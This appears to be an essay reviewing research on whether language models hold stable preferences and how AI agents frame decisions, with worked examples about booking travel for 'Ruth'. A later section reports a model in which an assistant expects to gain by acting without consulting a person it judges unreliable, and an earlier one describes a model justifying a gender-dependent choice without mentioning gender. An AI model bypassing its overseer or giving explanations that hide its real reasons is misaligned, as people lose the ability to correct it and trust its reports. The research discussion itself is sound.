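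Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others, much as before. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the middle every time. Khan and colleagues concluded that the answers depended largely on how the researchers had asked.

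The neutral answer may be less trustworthy than the forced choices. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the same model may deny favouring any country when asked outright, much as an employer may tell a survey that an applicant's sex makes no difference and still hire mostly men. But the forced choices may not show a preference either, since someone made to choose between two identical pens may always pick the one on the left without wanting it more. GPT-4o's answers fit both explanations. To distinguish them, one would have to test whether the tilt affects its work when nobody is asking about the value of lives, such as when it assesses applications for aid.

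Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such effects in realistic tasks. In one test, they offered models high-utility outcomes as a reward for better work. They concluded that coherent preferences in choice tasks are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model or affect its behaviour elsewhere. The reward test alone would leave some doubt, because a model might not expect to receive the reward or might already be doing its best.

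### Always picking A

Mazeika and colleagues do answer a related objection, that models sometimes pick whichever option comes first. They give this example from GPT-4o:

| Choice | Money listed as A | Car listed as A |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 or a car | car | car |
| $3,000 or a car | money | car |
| $10,000 or a car | money | money |

In the middle row, the model picks A in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the model does this because it is indifferent and has no other way to show it. Averaging the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, and the utility scale then predicts held-out answers considerably better.

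This is good evidence that position matters mainly when the model has no clear preference, but weaker evidence that the model is strictly indifferent. If $3,000 and the car were worth exactly the same to it, an offer of $3,100 should make it choose the money. If it kept picking A from $2,000 to $6,000, it would be more accurately described as having no settled ranking over that range, and the single number the scale assigns to the car would be too precise. The three sums in the example are too far apart to distinguish these cases.

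Other changes of format had larger effects. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, then reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of the answer's text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than people's answers typically differ between countries. Khan and colleagues also had models judge pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values. For some values, ratings changed greatly when the model had to give reasons first. They acknowledge that their experiments are limited, and that models' preferences may be stable in particular circumstances.

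### Abstract values and concrete dilemmas

If forced choices exaggerate weak preferences, allowing neutral answers should give a more reliable ranking. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The researchers asked the models which of two values should take priority in general, which gave a "stated" ranking. They then gave the models 3,000 written dilemmas in which each action served certain values, and used the values the models' choices favored to produce a "revealed" ranking. Even this second ranking reflects only what the models said they would do.

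In the expanded version of each test, a model could also answer that the two options were equal or that it depended. On the abstract questions, models gave these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Mahajan and colleagues compared the two rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
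|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Generally higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The rise in the second row suggests that the forced answers to the abstract questions were a mix of firm priorities and arbitrary ones. A model that says "it depends" may still have firm views about specific cases. Most people would also say "it depends" if asked whether honesty matters more than kindness, but would easily decide whether to tell a friend about a fraud.

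The fall in the third row is harder to interpret, because Mahajan and colleagues discard neutral answers before they rank the values. For example, if privacy gets one win and 99 neutral answers, while truthfulness gets 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 neutral answers, privacy ranks higher, with a win rate of 100% against 67%. Counting each neutral answer as half a win would put truthfulness ahead, by 60% to 50.5%. The researchers left neutral answers out because including them would create widespread ties, and they excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time. But a model that is neutral 95% of the time gives a decisive answer to only 150 dilemmas, which is very few for ranking 16 values. A correlation near zero may therefore mean that the second ranking is mostly noise, even if the model's firm priorities are the same in both tests. Mahajan and colleagues recommend that future measurements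 model neutral answers explicitly.

They also instructed each model to follow its own stated ranking in the dilemmas. This rarely brought the two rankings closer and often moved them further apart, so a model's stated priorities were not a reliable way to steer it.

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) measured how often a model endorsed a principle across ten wordings of each of 23 general questions, and how often its choices in specific cases followed that principle. The two frequencies differed by an average of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions despite the forced format.

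These averages probably overstate the inconsistency. In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It would have a car swerve into one person to spare five, but would not have it swerve into two people to spare five. Gu and colleagues count this as a deviation, but accepting one death to save five lives does not imply accepting two.

In another, more troubling example of theirs, the model played a character choosing between a better-looking partner and one with a higher income. It chose the better-looking partner when the character was Peter and the higher-income partner when the character was Kate, though their circumstances were otherwise the same. It justified Kate's choice by compatibility and didn't mention that she was a woman, so an observer who relied on its explanation would not have predicted the switch.

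Models' reports about themselves are sometimes fairly close to what they do. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested beliefs instead of preferences. They gave models descriptions of patients, asked for the probability of a disease in one conversation, and asked for a decision in a separate one. If the reported probability contains all the model's information about the disease, its decision should add no further information about who is actually ill. If a model reports 30% for two groups of patients but treats one group more often, and that group turns out to be sicker, the model had information that it left out of its report. This test doesn't assume anything about how the model values the possible outcomes, so it doesn't confuse beliefs with values, as happened with Ruth's umbrella. Yamin and colleagues found that the reports did leave out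 some information, but only a little in the strongest models.

### From questionnaires to games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) is the most direct test of whether elicited preferences carry over. Three models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, completed 15 choice tasks, ten of them established instruments from research on people. In a typical task, the model divides money between itself and a passive recipient, or gives some up to help the environment. The same models played three games with a partner who followed a rule that the researchers had disclosed. In one game, players contribute to a public good, in another they risk a shared loss if they contribute too little, and in the third they draw on a resource that can run out.

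Abels and colleagues described preferences in the tasks and the games with the same formula:

U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × payoff gap + v × environmental outcome

Here *a* measures altruism, and *m*, *q* and *v* are the weights on money, equality and the environment. A player can still choose badly by its own preferences, so in the games the researchers estimated its preferences and decision errors together. Their model allows a player to discount later rounds, look only one round ahead, repeat its last move or choose at random. Otherwise, the player follows the Boltzmann rule, which makes better actions more likely.

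When the researchers gave the models no instructions about what to value, the choice tasks put altruism at about one half for all three. The games put it close to zero. To see how much this matters, suppose that each token a player contributes to the public good returns 0.4 to the player and gives 0.8 to the partner, and that the player cares only about money. With *a* at one half, a contributed token is worth

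½ × (0.4 − 1) + ½ × 0.8 = 0.1

so the player should contribute everything. With *a* at zero it is worth −0.6, and the player should contribute nothing. The choice tasks also gave the environment more weight than the games did.

In the last round of every game, when there was nothing left to plan for, every model still earned more for itself than predicted from its answers to the choice tasks. Poor planning, which could make a generous player look selfish, therefore can't fully explain the gap.

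The results were more consistent when the researchers told the models what to value. They wrote 24 profiles, 23 of which specified a definite balance between money, equality and the environment, and compared the intended weights with those they inferred:

| | Choice tasks | Public good | Shared loss | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between intended and inferred weights | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
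| Average environmental weight when the profile valued only the environment | 0.945 | 0.879 | 0.985 | 0.423 |

The models followed the profiles in broad terms, but the second row shows how far one instruction could weaken in a particular game.

Across the profiles, preferences inferred from one game generally matched those inferred from another about as well as the intended weights did. For money and the environment, they matched better than preferences inferred from the choice tasks did. Abels and colleagues then used everything they had fitted in one game, including the decision errors, to predict choices in another without any changes. In most comparisons, this predicted the model's action at least as accurately as assuming that it followed its profile perfectly. It was modestly less accurate for Qwen's choices in the resource game, and for Muse's choices in the public goods game when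 predicted from the resource game.

This transfer is weaker evidence that the models have preferences of their own, because a model that receives the same profile in two games will behave similarly in both if it simply follows instructions. The games without profiles provide better evidence. Altruism was near zero in all of them, but all three models gave the environment more weight in the shared-loss game than in the resource game.

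### Whether there is a stable preference to find

All these mismatches could arise because the models have no stable preferences and make up an answer to suit each question, as people sometimes do. That seems plausible for GPT-4o's ranking of countries, which disappeared when it could decline to rank them. But it does not explain why GPT-4o chose $10,000 over a car whichever option came first, or why the largest models made almost no circular choices. A model could have firm preferences about some outcomes and none about others, and a forced choice would produce a ranking of both.

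Another possibility is that stable preferences exist but researchers have measured them badly. Llama's improvement from 0.2 to 0.7 supports this, since only the measurement changed. But Abels and colleagues allowed for decision errors and still found a large gap between the choice tasks and the games, which suggests that bad measurement isn't the main problem. They used only one description of each game and one wording of each profile, so a different description might still narrow the gap.

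The gap is easier to explain if a model's preferences depend on the kind of situation. A model may share money with a passive recipient but keep it when playing against a partner. This fits the low altruism in all three games, and it would make the choice tasks a fair measure of how the model treats passive recipients. But the games differ from the choice tasks in several ways at once, including the active partner, the repeated rounds and the number of competing aims, and nobody has yet varied these separately. Until someone does, researchers could define "a kind of situation" to fit any result. The explanation would be more convincing if researchers could use it to predict whether a model will share in a new task, such as a one-round game with a passive partner.

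## How an AI agent frames its own decisions

In all these tests, the researchers decided what the model was choosing between. An AI agent carrying out a task has to decide much of this itself. Before it compares options, it has to settle which ones to consider, which states and outcomes to tell apart, how far ahead to look, and which other decisions to treat as already made. Any of these choices can change what the agent does, even if its goal stays the same.

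Suppose Ruth is giving a talk in another city one evening and asks an agent to book her journey. It should keep the total cost down, counting each hour of travel as £10 and a missed talk as £200. The agent finds a train and a coach. The train costs £55 and takes two hours, and Ruth would need a £15 taxi from the station to the hotel she has booked. The coach costs £30, takes five hours and stops outside the hotel. The train comes to £90 and the coach to £80, so the agent books the coach. The table changes one part of the frame at a time:

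| Change to the frame | Train | Coach | What the agent books |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £90 | £80 | coach |
| Options: it also considers a lift with a colleague (£20, three hours) | £90 | £80 | lift, at £50 |
| States: there is one chance in ten that snow stops the coach and Ruth misses her talk | £90 | £100 | train |
| Horizon: it includes the journey home (£65 for a return by train, £60 by coach) | £135 | £160 | train |
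| Other decisions: it can move Ruth to a hotel by the station at the same price | £75 | £80 | train |

The agent values an hour of Ruth's time at £10 in both the first and third rows, but an observer who tried to infer its goal from these bookings, knowing only the prices and times, would reach contradictory conclusions. For the journey there, the coach saves £40 and takes three hours longer. The observer would infer from the first row that the agent values an hour at less than £13.33, and from the third row that it values an hour at more than that.

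### When a limited model is enough

The agent cannot consider everything, so it needs to know what it can safely leave out. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) compare someone who is aware of only some of the relevant facts and choices with someone who is aware of all of them. They give two conditions under which the best choice in the limited model is also part of the best overall plan.

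One condition concerns utility. Let *u*ᵣ be the utility of whatever the model covers and *u*ₒ the utility of everything it omits. Total utility must have the form

u = uᵣ + uₒ + k × uᵣ × uₒ

where *k* is a constant and both 1 + k × uᵣ and 1 + k × uₒ are always positive. The other condition is that the facts in the model are probabilistically independent of the facts outside it.

If *k* is zero, the two utilities add up, and the agent does not need independence. Ruth's dinner costs the same however she travels, so the agent can ignore it. The agent must consider her hotel, because the taxi fare depends on both the hotel and how she travels. It must also consider snow, which affects the coach but not the train.

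If *k* is not zero, multiplying the equation by *k* and adding 1 gives

1 + k × u = (1 + k × uᵣ) × (1 + k × uₒ)

When the two sets of facts are independent, the omitted part multiplies the value of every option by the same positive number, so it cannot change their order, just as a second, independent gamble made no difference to someone with constant absolute risk aversion.

A dinner booking shows why it matters whether the factors an agent leaves out are independent of those it considers. A garden table is worth 4 if it stays dry and 1 if it rains, an indoor table is worth 2 either way, and the chance of rain is 50%. The garden averages 2.5, so the agent books it. But the agent left out the company, which multiplies the value of the evening by 1.5 if it is good and 0.5 if it is poor. If good and poor company are equally likely in any weather, the garden is still the better choice. If good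 company comes only when it rains and poor company only when it is dry, the garden is worth ½ × 4 × 0.5 + ½ × 1 × 1.5 = 1.75, and the indoor table, still worth 2, is better.

Grant and Quiggin extend the result to someone who becomes aware of more over time. If the conditions hold at every stage, her decisions are *sequentially consistent*, meaning she would still think each earlier decision was right if she looked back with her wider awareness but set aside any news that had arrived since. Telling her about further possibilities would then only give her more to calculate. If the conditions fail, pointing out an overlooked possibility may help her.

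Grant and Quiggin call the conditions "quite stringent". Like Savage's test for a microcosm, the conditions are also hard to check without knowing the larger world. Grant and Quiggin suggest a partial remedy. Experience can give someone good reason to believe that a model is incomplete, even if she can't say what is missing, and she may do better to supplement expected utility with a rule of thumb such as the precautionary principle.

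### Discovering what the model left out

Suppose the coach is late. The agent considers two possible causes, roadworks (with probability 2/3) and a breakdown (1/3). Then it reads about a drivers' strike, which it had never considered. The usual rule for updating probabilities can't give the strike a probability, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities the agent had already considered.

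Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that the odds between the old possibilities should persist. If the agent gives the strike a probability of 1/4, it has 3/4 left for the other two causes and divides this in the same ratio as before:

| | Roadworks | Breakdown | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2/3 | 1/3 | – |
| After | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Ordinary learning removes possibilities and scales up the rest. This rule adds possibilities and scales down the rest, hence the name.

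Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences. In their model, a state specifies the consequence of every available act, so two acts and two possible consequences make four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Discovering a third act instead raises it to eight, because each old state splits in two. They assume that the person maximises expected utility before and after the discovery, and that the discovery does not change how she ranks lotteries with known odds. When she discovers a new consequence, they also assume that her ranking of two acts stays the same if both acts give the same result in every new state. Together these assumptions keep the odds between the old states unchanged. If those odds changed, she would rank some pair of bets on the old states differently, even though both bets gave the same result in every new state.

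The agent's choice can still change. Suppose waiting for the coach is worth 6 if the cause is roadworks and 0 otherwise, while switching to the train is worth 3.5 whatever the cause. The agent waits at first, because waiting is worth 4 on average. Once it thinks of a strike as another possible cause, that average falls to 3 and it switches to the train.

The rule also leaves the probability of the new possibility open. If the agent had given the strike 1/10, it would have ended up with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) shows that this freedom can make the rule appear to fail. An agent might be 90% confident in even odds between two events and 10% confident in odds of 2 to 1 for the first, and act on whichever view it holds with most confidence. When it discovers a new distinction, there may be ten ways of extending the even odds to cover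 it and only one way of extending the 2-to-1 odds. If the 90% is split equally among the ten extended views, each gets 9%, so the agent acts on the 2-to-1 view, which still has 10%. The odds it acts on have changed, though it applied the rule correctly to each view and to its confidence in them. This depends on the agent picking a single view. If it averaged its views instead, it would give the first event a probability of about 52% both before and after the discovery.

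A more basic objection is that new possibilities can be evidence about old ones. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, use counterexamples to argue that the rule is not a general requirement of rationality. They distinguish between discoveries that split old possibilities and discoveries that add new ones. In their example, someone wonders whether tonight's film is in French or German, and whether it is a thriller or a comedy. Realising that the language might be easy or difficult splits each possibility in two, while realising that the film might be a drama adds new ones.

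Either kind of discovery can change the old odds, though it doesn't always. Suppose the filmgoer thought a thriller and a comedy equally likely. Then language difficulty occurs to her. She thinks the cinema's owner would pick an easy film four times in five, and that 70% of the easy films but only 30% of the difficult ones are thrillers. Her probability for a thriller should now be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%. Similarly, suppose an agent that monitors Ruth's email account sees logins at 3 a.m. and thinks it twice as likely that a thief has her password as that only Ruth does. Then it learns that backup programs can log in at night. This makes the innocent explanation more plausible without doing the same for theft, so the odds of theft should fall.

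A defender of the rule could reply that both discoveries also bring in information, about the owner's taste or about how backups work, and that the rule covers only the change in awareness. Steele and Stefánsson think the two can't be separated in general, because becoming aware of new possibilities changes how a person understands the old ones. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to other counterexamples by distinguishing a first stage, in which the person revises her set of possibilities, from a second, in which she extends her beliefs to the revised set. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. The rule seems a sensible default when the agent can see no connection between the new possibility and the old ones, as with the strike, but a poor one for the logins.

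An agent could also reserve some probability for causes it has not thought of. If it starts with 1/2 for roadworks, 1/4 for a breakdown and 1/4 for "something else", it can later take the probability of a strike from "something else" and leave the other two unchanged. Critics object that nobody has a principled way to decide how much to reserve. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that this is no reason to reject catch-all possibilities, and that standard Bayesian theory handles new discoveries well by treating them all as finer divisions of existing possibilities. Including "something else" in the list also gives an AI agent a reason to keep looking for other causes.

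### When the descriptions themselves change

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, allows both states and outcomes to change, and allows each to be too coarse or to leave something out. Under six axioms modelled on Savage's, the person maximises expected utility within each description, and three rules connect one description to the next:

- The utilities of outcomes that stay the same may be rescaled, but the gaps between them keep their proportions.
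- The probabilities of events that stay the same keep their ratios, as in reverse Bayesianism.
- There are enough events, such as sequences of coin tosses, whose probabilities do not depend on the description.

Suppose the agent values arriving on time at 80, ten minutes late at 50 and an hour late at 0. After it realises that Ruth might not arrive at all, it may change these values to 98, 95 and 90, because this keeps the gaps between them in the ratio 3 to 5.

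The rules constrain only what the two descriptions share, so they allow some surprising reversals. Dietrich describes someone who thinks a war between two countries is likely, but finds it unlikely after dividing it into an attack by one and an attack by the other, since neither seems plausible. Dividing an event can also make it seem more likely, as with a delay to Ruth's coach. If the agent treats "a serious delay" as a single state, it may give that state a probability of 3%, so the coach's expected cost is £80 + 0.03 × £200 = £86, less than the train's £90. If it lists five causes of delay and gives each 2%, the coach's expected cost is £100, and the train is cheaper.

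Expected utility is partition invariant, meaning it stays the same however finely the possibilities are divided, but only if the probability of a coarse event equals the sum of the probabilities of its parts. In Dietrich's model, the agent always uses the same formula, but its estimates depend on how the possibilities are described. Dietrich also defines a stricter agent whose estimates always add up across descriptions, but asks why someone who could take account of the finer possibilities wouldn't have thought of them in the first place.

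### An agent inside its own model

Ruth's agent also has to decide how to represent its own future actions. A refundable train ticket costs £8 extra, and there is a 20% chance that the organisers will cancel the talk. If they do, a later session of the same agent will have to claim back the £55 fare. If the agent is sure it will claim, the right to a refund is worth 0.2 × £55 = £11, so it should pay the £8. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that it will remember, the right is worth £5.50, so it should not.

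In Savage's framework, only states have probabilities. Claiming the refund is an act, so it has none. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* argues that this makes the framework a poor fit for an agent that is part of the world it models, and proposes two requirements. *Richness* means that a framework should cover every proposition the agent can consider, including those about itself. *Austerity* means that a framework should not force the agent to consider anything the agent thinks impossible. Savage's framework also violates austerity, because it requires the agent to rank acts such as the impossible omelet.

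The essay favors the framework of Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, which treats states, acts and outcomes all as propositions. "It will snow" and "I will claim the refund" each have a probability and a desirability. The desirability of a proposition that covers several cases is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by probability, as in the example of being late by bus. The framework doesn't fix a rule for choosing, so an agent can use it to pick either the act it would be happiest to learn it had performed or the act with the best effects.

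In a comment on the essay, one reader reasonably defends Savage's framework by pointing out that "state" and "act" can be interpreted broadly. The agent could count its later session as part of the environment and treat "the later session claims the refund" as a state. That works for the ticket, but the agent then has to redraw the boundary between itself and the world for each decision. The same reader suggests that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework requires more of the agent, because it has to rank a more structured and theory-laden set of objects.

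An agent's beliefs are harder to infer in a framework based on preferences between propositions. According to the discussion of the essay, these preferences do not determine a unique set of probabilities without further assumptions. Savage's theorem does give a unique set, but only if an observer can find prizes of constant value.

Austerity can also exclude too much from an agent's model. An agent that is already certain it will book the coach would have to leave out "I book the train", and could not compare the two. The essay's defenders accept that a strong version of austerity rules out some reasoning about what the agent will not do, but they suggest that much of this reasoning is about future choices. For example, "I should have taken the train" can mean "take the train next time". This seems right for regrets, but an agent still needs both options in its model when it chooses.

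Jeffrey and Bolker's framework is more natural for an agent that has to predict its own behaviour, but it doesn't add propositions the agent never considered. If the agent leaves the lift with a colleague off its list, neither framework will add it.

### Leaving some comparisons open

The option of asking Ruth is easy to overlook. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies when an assistant will choose it. In the paper's model, an assistant learns what a person wants from the preferences she reports, then decides whether to act or defer to her. The assistant always stays under her supervision if she is fully rational, but if she makes mistakes, it does so only if it accounts for its uncertainty about her preferences.

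A simplified calculation shows how her apparent mistakes matter. The agent thinks there is a 60% chance that booking now would gain Ruth 10 units of utility and a 40% chance that it would cost her 10. Booking without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks, and she approves good bookings and rejects bad ones with probability *q*, asking is worth

0.6 × 10 × q − 0.4 × 10 × (1 − q) = 10q − 4

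This is 6 if she is always right and 1 if she is no more accurate than a coin toss. When *q* is below 0.6, the agent expects to do better by not asking.

Benavoli and colleagues point out that forced choices can make a sensible person appear to choose at random. Suppose Ruth cannot say whether a quiet journey alone is better or worse than a noisy one with her sister. If the agent makes her pick, she may pick differently on different days. The agent infers from these reversals that she is unreliable, and so has less reason to consult her about anything. Benavoli and colleagues therefore argue that an assistant should allow for *incomplete preferences*, in which a person neither prefers one of the options nor is indifferent between them.

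The argument gives a good reason to let people answer "I can't compare these", but it is less clear that an assistant needs incomplete preferences to avoid the mistake. The assistant could estimate Ruth's reliability separately for each kind of question, and still trust her about trains when she wavers about her sister. It would have to notice which questions are hard for her, though, and it could learn that directly if she were able to answer "I can't compare these".

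### Taking over a frame from the request

The wording of a request also partly determines how an agent frames a decision. Two experiments from 2026 tested how much this wording matters. Both supplied the options, so they do not show which options a model would have thought of itself.

In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to imagine a vote in which everyone picks A or B. Everyone who picks A survives, but those who pick B die if too few others pick it. They asked each model 20 times with each of two wordings, which they describe as logically equivalent. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with one wording and 68.8% with the other. The three Mistral models went from 0% to 100%, while the three DeepSeek models went only from 25% to 35%.

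The wordings are not quite equivalent, though. In the one that produced 4.3%, the models were told that anyone who picks A survives, but not what happens to those who pick B if at least half do so. In the other, they were told that everyone survives if more than half pick B, but had to infer that picking A is always safe. A careful reader can work out the missing fact in each version, but it is easy to miss. The 64.5-point difference therefore reflects both a change of emphasis and a change in what the models were explicitly told.

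Reasoning seems to reduce the effect. The share choosing B rose from 5% to 81% between the wordings in trials without visible reasoning, and from 0.3% to 25% in trials with it. Wang and Zhang treat this comparison as exploratory, and the models that showed their reasoning may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used a cleaner contrast, modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Six models chose between a safe option and a gamble in four scenarios, each worded in terms of gains or losses. The models could first read up to two, three or four of seven cards with further details about the options, or none. The table gives the framing gap, which is the share choosing the safe option under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, in percentage points:

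| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

The experiment gives only weak support for the idea that an agent can avoid being swayed by wording if it gathers more information. Most of the details on the cards counted against the gamble, so they gave models a reason to choose the safe option under either wording. Under gain wording, the models already chose it at least 83% of the time without cards, so a general push towards safety would narrow the gap between wordings even if the models were as sensitive to wording as before. Each card set also described the outcomes in terms of both gains and losses, which may have helped narrow the gap by itself. The format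 changed as well, because the models answered in one step without cards but in two steps with them. The format was the same for two cards as for four, so it can't explain why GPT-4o mini's gap grew from 36 points to 66 as it read more.

None of the six models reasoned before answering. Chandramouli and Gernand cite Ge and colleagues' comparison of 20 models, in which conversational models were sensitive to gain and loss wording but reasoning models largely were not. An agent that reasons before it acts may therefore be much less swayed by whether Ruth asks it to "save £40" or "avoid losing £40". But it could still reason carefully about the train and the coach and never consider a lift from Ruth's colleague.
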